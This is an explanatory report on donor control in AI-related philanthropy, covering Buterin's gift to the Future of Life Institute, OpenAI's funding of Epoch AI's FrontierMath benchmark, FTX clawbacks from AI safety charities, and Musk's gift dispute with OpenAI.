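Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a much larger gift in 2021 and attached no conditions. The gift came from his holdings of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half of the supply as a publicity stunt. According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*, the paper value of his tokens soon passed $1 billion. Buterin expected the bubble to burst and hurried to get rid of them. He swapped some for Ethereum's own currency and donated the proceeds to various causes, then split the rest equally between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort in India.

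A charity may receive much less than the paper value of such a gift, because prices may fall before it finds buyers, and selling a large holding pushes them down further. FLI recorded $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, compared with less than $500,000 the year before, so almost all of it must have been Buterin's tokens. It also recorded a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets that year. That leaves about $547 million, roughly consistent with Buterin's recollection that FLI cashed out around $500 million. In 2022, FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments, bringing the two losses to about 41% of the gift's recorded value.

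The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes Buterin's gift as "unconditional" on its website's *Finances* page and says that part of it serves as an endowment. Only a donor can require a charity to preserve an endowment forever, and Buterin did not, so FLI's directors could lawfully have spent the whole gift in the first year. In its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025, FLI reported no donor-imposed restrictions on any of its assets.

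Instead, they moved much of it to related charities. FLI gave away $372.7 million in 2022, about 35 times its total spending from 2015 to 2019. The largest known grant was $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. According to tax data published by Siviq, the new foundation's board consisted of Tegmark, Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark, four of FLI's five directors. The foundation made one grant that year, $10 million to a donor-advised fund.

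In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, over 99% of FLI's income. The published accounts do not trace individual dollars, but the simplest explanation is that Buterin's gift is funding FLI through Lightcone, whose board is much the same as FLI's. In 2022 Lightcone classified all its assets as donor-restricted, and its donor was FLI. If that classification is right, FLI's directors chose all the restrictions on the money.

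### From research grants to campaigning

FLI reported no salaries in its tax returns for 2014 to 2020. The best-paid person on its 2021 return was Jared Brown, director of US and international policy, at about $124,000. By 2024 it was also paying a director of policy, a director of US policy and a director of communications between $180,000 and $205,000 each, before benefits. It calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

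The table below compares FLI's grants to other organizations with its spending on its own programs, which include policy work and outreach. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

| Year | Grants to other organizations | FLI's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $372.7 million | $5.1 million |
| 2023 | $9.2 million | $6.1 million |
| 2024 | $7.3 million | $8.6 million |
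| 2025 | $26.7 million | $17.6 million |

Spending on FLI's own programs more than tripled in three years. Media and outreach alone cost $5.8 million in 2025, up from roughly $1.9 million the year before. Grantmaking was still FLI's largest expense in 2025, at 58% of the total.

It is harder to work out how much of the grant money pays for research. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy around the European Union's AI Act, several million dollars to a group that works on improving news and information, and grants for university research into the effects of nuclear war. The accounts show a clear rise in FLI's own campaigning, but the claim that FLI has turned away from research in general is an inference.

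FLI's staff now take part openly in political fights. A new political committee called Leading the Future began raising money to oppose AI regulation. Michael Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, called it a sign of desperation after the industry had failed to block state AI laws, according to Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms*. None of this appears to conflict with FLI's stated mission, since "initiatives for safeguarding life" is broad enough to cover a media campaign. American charities may also advocate for policies and, within limits, lobby for them.

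Buterin has objected, though not on legal grounds. In a March 2026 post on X, he responded to people who kept linking him to FLI's policies because he had funded it. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reported his view that the gift was not an endorsement of everything FLI does, and that giving money does not entitle a donor to a say in its decisions. FLI's website likewise says that Buterin, its largest donor "by far," has no formal or informal role.

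He disagreed with FLI about methods. He worried that large political campaigns over AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a worldwide backlash. COINTURK NEWS quoted him as warning against "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools," although he had supplied the money himself. He feared that strict rules could restrict or ban open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. He also doubted that national security agencies should be exempt from such rules, since governments have caused disasters of their own. He praised some of FLI's work.

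FLI had little financial reason to respond. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended a $176,000 grant to FLI, equal to more than a third of FLI's income that year, and could probably have gotten FLI to listen by threatening not to renew it. That is the latest grant to FLI that Open Philanthropy lists. By 2024, FLI's income from individual and new donors was $85,000, according to an earlier version of its *Finances* page, while its spending was about $17 million. If all those donors had left in protest, FLI would have lost about 0.5% of its budget.

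Buterin's post may still make it harder for anyone to use his name in support of FLI's policies, or to blame him for them. The latest audited accounts end more than two months before he wrote it, so they cannot show whether FLI changed its spending afterwards. FLI had already disclaimed any role for him on the earlier version of its page, so his post probably did not prompt the disclaimer.

Moskovitz's advisors had told him that critics would blame him for the grants of any organization he endowed. Buterin's experience suggests they were right, since he gave up all control and was still answering for FLI's politics five years later.

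### Who paid for FrontierMath

The first complaint about Epoch AI came from people who had worked for it. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the project only after that announcement, first in a line of thanks in a revised version of its paper.

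In January 2025 an Epoch contractor known as Meemi complained on LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential and that most had assumed only Epoch would use them. According to AI News, Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, said that six contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's special access and would have reconsidered taking part. Hong's account is secondhand and covers about a tenth of the contributors, but Epoch later acknowledged that many had not known who the sponsor was.

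According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch was holding back so that it could test models independently. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

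This access matters because a developer can make a model look much better than it is by training it on a test's answers. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said OpenAI had made "a verbal agreement" not to use the material in training. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about whether it had used its access when training o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the way o3 had been presented "manipulative and disgraceful." His suspicion was understandable, but no misuse of the access has been documented.

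Epoch's first explanation was also incomplete in two ways. Besiroglu had said that OpenAI's contract prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In its fuller statement, Epoch explained that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Its failure to tell them was therefore its own. Besiroglu had also cited a set of problems "unseen" by OpenAI as a safeguard, but Epoch was still finalizing that set, and OpenAI would receive the questions, though not the answers.

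OpenAI paid for FrontierMath as commissioned work, which gave it rights that donors seldom get. It owned what it had paid for and could control who else saw it. Philanthropists who had supported Epoch's general work had no comparable claim. The mathematicians were also in a weak position, because their agreements protected the problems from leaking but apparently included no promise about who would see them.

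Even so, Epoch responded quickly to the criticism, and by the end of January it had apologized, published the main terms of the deal and begun contacting contributors individually. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both to the public. It also said that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for the pilot version of the test.

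Epoch probably gave in so quickly because it needed the critics. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of problems, which only mathematicians could write, and a test is of little use if people do not trust the organization that runs it. The critics' demands were also easy to meet, because Epoch could disclose a sponsor without losing it. OpenAI kept both the problems and its access to them. The new disclosure rules are only Epoch's own policy, which nobody outside Epoch has an obvious right to enforce.

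### Three researchers leave to automate work

Three months after his apology, Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start Mechanize. The company planned to build tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI models could practice office jobs. Its stated goal was "the full automation of all work," according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*. Besiroglu estimated the potential market as everything people earn, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

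Dyos (2025) reported a harsh reaction in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, replied that he respected the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see this. An Epoch director joked that a "comms crisis" was just what he had wanted for his birthday. Epoch wished its departing colleagues well from its official account, which some critics took as an endorsement.

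Many of the critics cared about AI safety and felt that their side had paid for the company's head start. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, had supported it as part of its work on the risks of AI. One critic wrote that the founders had basically taken Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. Habryka wondered whether the company would have to pay Epoch for using its tests. Others compared the departure to the founding of Anthropic, another company that advances AI and was started by people with ties to effective altruism.

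There is little evidence of misuse. Mechanize's three founders had worked at Epoch, and Open Philanthropy paid for much of Epoch's research. When asked for proof that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, the critic said only that the founders had previously worked for a group it funded. The ban on private benefit could have applied if Epoch had given a private company its tests or data for free, but there is no public evidence that Epoch did so. The founders certainly took their knowledge and experience with them, but a donor does not own those.

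Some defenders also questioned whether Epoch had ever been a safety organization. Both people who wanted to slow AI down and people who wanted to speed it up used its research on where AI was heading. Barnett had argued publicly for some time that the usual fears about AI were exaggerated. On this view, Open Philanthropy had paid for good research and received it. If it had also wanted staff who shared its worries, it should have asked about their opinions or made them a condition of the grant.

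Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, gave a similar answer. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He supported faster development, partly because it might help his older relatives, but stressed that this was his own opinion and that Epoch's staff held a range of views. He stayed at Epoch. The founders of Mechanize defended the company, arguing that automating labor would produce enormous growth and much higher living standards.

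The most careful criticism was that donors might have given to Epoch because of views that its leaders held in 2023 but dropped before the money ran out. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to cover its work through September 2025. One commenter asked whether an organization in that position should offer to return its unspent money or pass it on to a group closer to the donors' aims. The commenter compared Epoch to a progressive advocacy group that moves toward the center and keeps spending progressives' money, but conceded that Epoch's shift was smaller and that its donors had probably received the research they paid for.

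Another participant asked where such a duty would end. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had recently decided to focus on AI, and presumably some of its donors cared more about other causes. If every change of emphasis created such a duty, charities could hardly learn from their own work. This is a good objection for ordinary changes of mind, and it is probably why the law requires donors to state restrictions in advance.

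### When criticism works as a sanction

Epoch changed its rules after the FrontierMath complaint, but the much louder protest over Mechanize led to no similar change that outsiders could see. The FrontierMath critics had a specific complaint. Epoch could check and admit that it had failed to tell people something they reasonably wanted to know, and it could tell the next group. The Mechanize critics mostly objected to what three former Epoch employees believed and planned to do. Epoch could not have ordered them back, and an apology would not have stopped Mechanize.

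Losing its main funder would have hurt Epoch far more than angry posts. But Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, renewed its support with a large grant that Epoch is using to grow. It may have raised the matter privately or asked for assurances first, although no public record shows that it did. The renewal suggests that Epoch's research mattered more to the funder than where some of the researchers had gone.

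Public criticism can also hurt donors. Sevilla drew a good deal of it for saying openly that he wanted faster AI development partly for the sake of his friends and family, and he complained that people expected him to pretend not to put those closest to him first. One defender suspected that critics really objected to his honesty about this motive. If leaders of small organizations conclude that they will be attacked for candor, they will keep their motives to themselves, and funders will learn of those motives later than they would like.

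A donor can deal with some of this before paying. Suppose a donor gives a research group $1 million in general support for two and a half years, and after two years, with $200,000 left, the group's leaders announce that they now want to speed AI up. Under an ordinary general support grant, the group can keep the money and carry on. If the agreement requires it to report a major change of mission and return unspent funds at the donor's request, the donor can recover the $200,000, though not the $800,000 already spent. Shorter grants would also limit the loss, but they would leave the group less able to plan ahead or hire, and more dependent on its funder's approval.

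## The FTX Future Fund: grants that recipients had to pay back

A bankrupt donor's creditors can sometimes recover money that a charity has already spent as agreed, which a donor who regrets a gift can seldom do. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, lawyers for its bankruptcy estate, which collects a failed company's property for its creditors, asked charities to return FTX's donations, including several charities that worked on AI safety. The demands did not depend on whether a charity had broken any term of its grant.

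### What the fund promised and paid

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to causes connected with effective altruism. In February 2022 his FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund made around $100 million in grants before it shut down that November, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Three AI safety recipients discussed below, the Center for AI Safety, Lightcone Infrastructure and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), received nearly $12 million from FTX in total, so AI safety probably received at least a tenth of the grant money.

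The fund had also promised money that it had not yet paid. Its staff resigned as FTX collapsed, and in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said they expected many of these grants to go unpaid. The Deep Dive reported that a doctoral student at Cambridge had to leave his program. People in his position could file a claim in the bankruptcy, but they would have to show that the promise was enforceable, and even then they would compete with FTX's customers for whatever was left.

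A former employee has done better so far. In January 2026 the bankruptcy court let Ross Rheingans-Yoo direct $650,000 of his FTX bonus pay to the nonprofit 1Day Sooner, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026). The trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors filed notice of an appeal. A bonus is pay for work, so a claim to it is generally stronger than a claim to a promised gift.

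Some recipients had received only part of their grants. The news organization ProPublica had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on biosecurity. ProPublica (2022) announced in December 2022 that it had ended the grant and would return the money, but it did not reach an agreement with the estate until November 2023. It had been waiting to learn whom to repay, which was sensible because a charity that repays the wrong party may have to pay twice.

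### How a gift becomes a debt

If a company pays some creditors or gives property away shortly before it fails, less is left for everyone else it owes. Bankruptcy law therefore lets the estate ask a court to reverse certain payments, which is called a clawback.

One kind of claim lets the estate recover preferences, which are payments on existing debts that an insolvent company makes in the 90 days before it files for bankruptcy (a year, if the creditor is an insider). The estate shares the recovered money among the creditors, so that those paid just before the filing don't do better than the rest. FTX filed on November 11, 2022, so the 90 days began on August 13. Most grants aren't preferences, because a gift usually pays no debt, but an installment that was already due under a binding grant agreement might be one.

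Fraudulent transfer claims are a bigger danger to charities. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done anything fraudulent. Federal law covers transfers in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, and the estate can also use state law, which usually goes back four years. It can win in either of two ways:

- **Actual fraud:** the company made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The donor's intent matters here, and the recipient's does not.
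- **Constructive fraud:** the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, or became insolvent as a result. Nobody's intent matters.

A gift meets the first half of the constructive fraud test almost by definition. The estate then has to prove insolvency, which was much easier for gifts made in 2022 than for gifts made in FTX's early years.

A recipient who took the money in good faith and gave value for it has a defense, and can keep the money up to the value given. A shop that sold FTX laptops at the normal price would be safe, and so would most employees. A commenter on Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* contrasted charities with people who had exchanged work or goods for their money. A charity can usually show good faith, but it gave the donor nothing in exchange. It could argue that FTX got the AI safety research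 it wanted, but courts generally consider value from the creditors' side, and the research could not be used to repay FTX's customers.

Congress gave charities some protection in the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998, passed after bankruptcy trustees had tried to recover people's donations to their churches. The act protects gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or more if the donor usually gave more. But the donor must be a human being, and FTX's grants came from companies. The act also protects only against claims of constructive fraud. A commenter debating the law with Lightcone's Habryka pointed out that it would therefore be little help to charities whose donor had meant to defraud creditors. Even if Bankman-Fried had made the gifts personally, the estate could have tried to prove that he meant to defraud creditors.

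The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post written for recipients, that deadline passed in November 2024. A demand letter did not extend the deadline, but a recipient could agree to extend it by signing a tolling agreement. Recipients abroad may face longer periods under their own countries' laws. One recipient in New Zealand planned to wait six years before feeling completely safe, though he doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue his small grant.

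### A $1 million grant with $700,000 already spent

Suppose FTX had given the invented AI safety institute $1 million in January 2022. By the time the estate writes to it, the institute has spent $700,000 on salaries and has $300,000 left. The estate can ask for the full $1 million because its claim is for what the institute received. The researchers can almost certainly keep their pay, since they worked for it in good faith, so the institute has to find the other $700,000 itself.

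If the institute has enough other money to pay, it has to compare the cost of settling with the cost of a trial. Suppose its lawyers put the chance of losing at 80% and expect to charge $200,000. A trial would then cost an average of $800,000 in repayment plus $200,000 in fees, or $1 million, as much as repaying the whole grant at once. Settling for $600,000 would save the institute $400,000 on average and let its staff get back to work.

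If the institute has only the $300,000, a judgment for $1 million would probably close it, and the estate would collect at most $300,000, less its legal costs, so the estate has a reason to settle for less. The institute can't use another donor's restricted gift to pay the estate. It would have to use unrestricted funds or ask someone to donate money for the settlement.

### What recipients repaid

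These are the sums for five of the recipients, most of them from the organizations' own statements:

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Repaid | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million in 2022 | all of it | 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | no public figure | |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | about $4 million | $1.7 million | 2024 |
| GiveWell | $1.5 million, through another charity | $625,000 | May 2024 |
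| ARC | $1.25 million | all of it, less expenses | 2024 |

Effective Ventures consisted of two charities, one American and one British, that acted as fiscal sponsors for many of effective altruism's best-known projects, including 80,000 Hours. Its *EV updates* gives the total repaid as $26,786,503. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of that, which leaves $22.54 million for the American one.

The American charity had the most money at stake of any recipient, but it got no discount. A commenter in a thread that Habryka started thought the charity had no viable defense for the 2022 money. In return for full payment, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Those claims were weaker because the 2018 transfers were more than four years old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and it was less clear that Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, had been insolvent at the time.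 The charity may also have agreed to pay in full to avoid bad publicity from a trial.

The Center for AI Safety received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. In October 2023, the same month that Open Philanthropy recommended its exit grant to the Center, FTX asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to get information about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). There seems to be no public account of how the matter ended.

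ARC, which studies how to align AI with human interests, found it easy to decide to return its FTX grant. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It had spent little of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace it, so it set the money aside and returned it in 2024, after deducting legal and administrative costs. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for organizations that had already spent their grants. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risks, returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

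Habryka reported that Lightcone had spent almost all of the roughly $4 million on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a shared office by the time FTX collapsed. He offered the estate about $700,000, which was most of Lightcone's cash and more than it had left uncommitted when FTX failed. The estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer, then sued on May 13, 2024.

FTX sought about $5 million, which it claimed had helped buy a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone runs as a conference venue, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. Habryka disputed this. He said about $1 million of the money was a deposit FTX had put up for the hotel purchase. The deposit had never belonged to Lightcone, he said, and the company handling the sale still held it. FTX was due to get it back at about the time it went bankrupt. The complaint listed six transfers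 between March 3 and October 3, 2022. All were well within the two-year period for fraudulent transfers, and three were within the 90-day period for preferences.

A fiscal sponsor can also be sued over grants to its projects. Lightcone was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, and PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists that charity as the first defendant. Another defendant was a separate corporation called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc. Habryka said this corporation had never done anything, and that the most real event in its history was his $50 deposit into its bank account.

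The case settled for $1.7 million. In Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that legal fees took another 15% of the grant money, or about $600,000, and that he spent most of his energy on the defense for a year. Together, the settlement and fees came to more than half of what FTX had given.

GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poor, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Ventures Fund, and sent it to its recommended charities in May 2022. The FTX estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less their costs. GiveWell agreed and paid from unrestricted funds, which ensured that the estate would not pursue the charities GiveWell had sent the money to.

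A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing. According to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. They concluded that pursuing the smallest ones would cost more than it would recover, although some recipients of less than $50,000 had received demand letters.

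In November 2024, as the deadline approached, the estate filed more than thirty new suits against a range of defendants, including Nonlinear, a nonprofit that now works on AI safety and had received about $570,000, and the Goodly Institute, which had received $680,000 to build AI tools for decision-making. White, in *Not just one bad apple*, described such grants as money wasted on Bankman-Fried's friends. That criticism may affect reputations, but the estate did not need to prove waste, because a constructive fraud claim is just as strong against a charity that spent all the money well.

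### Whether charities should have to repay

Habryka thought bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" on this point and noted that several judges who had ruled against charities had called for reform. He suggested extending the 1998 act's protection to gifts from companies and foundations. He had an obvious interest in such a change, and he could not argue his case fully because of the lawsuit.

The commenter he was debating replied that a charity had at least done some of its work with the money, while FTX's victims had received nothing for theirs. Protecting recent gifts would also tempt people running a failing company to give its money to their favorite causes instead of paying its debts. If Congress did protect company gifts, it would need a limit that suited both technology firms and grocery chains with thin profit margins. The commenter doubted that any reasonable limit would cover sums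 as large as those FTX gave away.

The commenter's argument is stronger, at least for large grants made months before a collapse. The case for repayment weakened in early 2024, when the estate told the court that it expected to pay customers in full. But this meant the value of their holdings in November 2022, and cryptocurrency prices had since risen sharply. Full repayment also wouldn't settle whether FTX was insolvent when it made the gifts. ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider returning its grant if customers unexpectedly got all their money back, but it returned the grant anyway.

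### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures made the largest changes. It tightened its checks on donors, hired more in-house lawyers and decided to turn its projects into independent organizations over the following one to two years. When a fiscal sponsor and its projects are one legal entity, a claim over one project's grant is made against the whole charity. Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement. It said the settlement money had either come from FTX or been set aside with the original donor's support.

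Stricter donor checks would probably not have exposed the fraud at FTX. The law firm Mintz, which investigated for Effective Ventures, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of it, and professional investors with far more money at stake had missed it too. A charity can still ask a company for audited accounts before accepting millions of dollars from it, and could spend the money slowly if the company refuses.

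Recipients also needed legal advice, which was expensive and not always good. Open Philanthropy's lawyers followed the case and put together resources for affected charities. Habryka spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, who told him not to answer the estate's letters yet. He came to think this advice had been a mistake, and the estate later complained in its suit that he had ignored its letters.

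Other funders replaced some of the lost money. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million to ARC for general support over two years, the same amount ARC was setting aside, though the grant description doesn't mention FTX. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy declined to give Lightcone anything for a settlement. Jaan Tallinn and the organization behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, provided the $1.7 million instead, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn expected to pay only half of what the fund recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

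A charity would be safest leaving a company's gift unspent until it could no longer be clawed back, but that takes four years under most state laws, and few donors want their money to sit in a bank that long. Keeping some unrestricted savings is more practical, especially for a charity that gets much of its money from one company, though it is hard to do after losing a major funder. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, and in late 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank.

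## Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI: did they carry binding terms?

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, he first had to show that a promise existed, whereas FTX's estate could demand gifts back without showing that a charity had broken one. Musk had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, on the condition, he said, that it remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. OpenAI replied that he had attached no terms. Neither side could produce a signed gift agreement, so they argued over emails, founding documents and what people remembered of conversations years earlier.

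### What Musk gave, and by what route

In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026) put Musk's gifts at approximately $38 million, a little under 29% of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. Most of Musk's money came in payments of $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017. Another $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 until September 2020, more than two years after Musk had left the board. The judge had given a total of more than $44 million in an earlier order, written before the two sides had finished exchanging evidence.

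Musk gave all of this money to OpenAI through other organizations. While OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption, it asked him to give to its fiscal sponsor, YC.org, which assured him beforehand that it would be able to pass the money on. Once OpenAI had its exemption, Musk paid into donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and recommended grants to OpenAI. His agreements with all three organizations said he would no longer control the money after paying it in. In practice the organizations did what he wanted, and neither side could name a payment that any of them had failed to pass on.

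Musk also gave OpenAI some Tesla cars and named four employees who should have them. According to OpenAI, those four received the cars as bonuses. Of the gifts in the case, the cars most clearly came with a specific instruction, which OpenAI seems to have followed.

### What the founders said to each other

In June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk a plan for a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world." Musk answered, "Agree on all." The founders also agreed that a foundation would own the technology and that safety should be "a first-class requirement." The certificates they filed in Delaware and California stated that OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person." In April 2016 Musk wrote that no one company or person should control AI's power, and that this was "why we created OpenAI."

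These messages leave little doubt that the founders shared an aim, but Musk did not make his donations conditional on it in any of them. He came much closer to doing so in September 2017. By then the founders doubted that donations could ever pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, appeared to favor adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow," but insisted that OpenAI remain a philanthropic endeavor.

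On September 20 Musk told the others to either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He wrote that he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup." Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and later joined OpenAI's board.

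Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor quoted in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), asked whether Altman's reply gave Musk a valid claim or was an "illusory promise," which sounds like a commitment but doesn't bind the speaker. OpenAI said the assurances expressed only present feelings.

By OpenAI's account, Musk had already stopped his quarterly payments in August 2017, before the September exchange. If so, what Altman wrote then could not have set the terms of those payments. It could only have affected the rent that Musk kept paying, which came to just under $10 million after he resigned from the board in February 2018.

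Brockman kept private notes, which Musk's side obtained through the lawsuit and called a diary. After a meeting with Musk in November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp," a for-profit company with a social purpose. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him." In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would do its best to remain a nonprofit.

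The notes are embarrassing for OpenAI, but they are better evidence of deceit than of a gift's terms. Donor and recipient must both know about a term, and Musk had not seen the notes when he paid. Some entries do help his case on the terms, because they suggest Brockman understood that Musk cared about the nonprofit structure and would have good reason to feel cheated if OpenAI abandoned it.

### What happened to the nonprofit's assets

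In March 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and any profit beyond it would go to the nonprofit. The cap was above $250 billion, so the nonprofit would not receive its share for a long time. OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the for-profit arm. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

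In March 2018 Altman shared plans for a commercial venture with Microsoft, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked colleagues in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back." Scott had no part in Musk's gifts, so his email is weak evidence of their terms. But the judge treated it as evidence that Microsoft may have known it was helping OpenAI break its duties to donors, and she let that claim against Microsoft go to trial.

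The rest of the written record favored OpenAI. Apart from the emails, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists," according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with Musk. Its tax returns and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts, and OpenAI pointed out that Musk had access to them and never objected.

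Musk had also lost or given up his contract claims by the time the judge considered the trust. She had dismissed his claim that OpenAI broke an express contract. In October 2025 she made him choose between two weaker claims, and he gave up the one based on an implied contract. That left him with claims of breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

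### Was there a charitable trust?

To create a charitable trust in California, a person must show an intention to create a trust, there must be property for the trust to hold, and the purpose must be charitable. Nobody has to use the word "trust." Justice Vogel (2005), in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, repeated the rule that a donor can create a trust with words of condition.

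A condition can also create a conditional gift instead of a trust. The recipient then owns the money outright and has no enforceable duty to do what the donor asked, but loses the money if the condition fails. Under a trust, the recipient has a duty that a court can enforce. When a donor's wording is unclear, California judges usually prefer to treat the gift as a trust, because taking a gift away is harsh and does nothing for the public the donor wanted to help. Musk had told the court that he kept no right to get his money back, so a trust suited his case better.

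Musk's cash was clearly property that could be held in trust. He said he had also contributed his time, expertise, reputation and contacts, but OpenAI answered that these cannot be held in trust, and California authority supports that position. The dispute was mostly about whether his gifts had a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust.

OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts carried no binding terms, because every term he named already appeared in its certificate of incorporation or other public documents. Musk testified that he had attached two fundamental terms, open source and nonprofit status. Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that there was a genuine dispute over whether he had. She also rejected the idea that a term must add something to the charity's existing mission, since a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a trust even if the hospital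 already does research.

The comparison with the hospital gives Musk only limited support. A gift for research rules out many of a hospital's ordinary uses of money, such as treating patients. A promise to remain a nonprofit governs the whole organization rather than limiting which of its activities the money can fund, and almost any donor to any charity could claim to have relied on one. Openness looks more like a normal restriction, because OpenAI could have limited Musk's money to work that it published. But the 2015 certificate committed OpenAI to open source only "when applicable," so Musk would have had to show that he and the others had agreed to a firmer commitment.

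Musk's best answer is that he was unlike almost any other donor. He co-founded the charity, co-chaired it, threatened to stop paying if it gave up its nonprofit status, and got written reassurance within a day. His lawyers also argued that the rule about general-purpose gifts applies only to members of the public, not to founders. The judge called that argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rely on it.

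Even if Musk had proved both terms, a jury would have had to decide what they meant. After OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit controlled it and was due to receive the profits above the cap. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had remained a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary, while Musk could argue that a nonprofit without staff or technology was a shell. The emails that the judge listed do not show which interpretation Musk and Altman had in mind in 2017.

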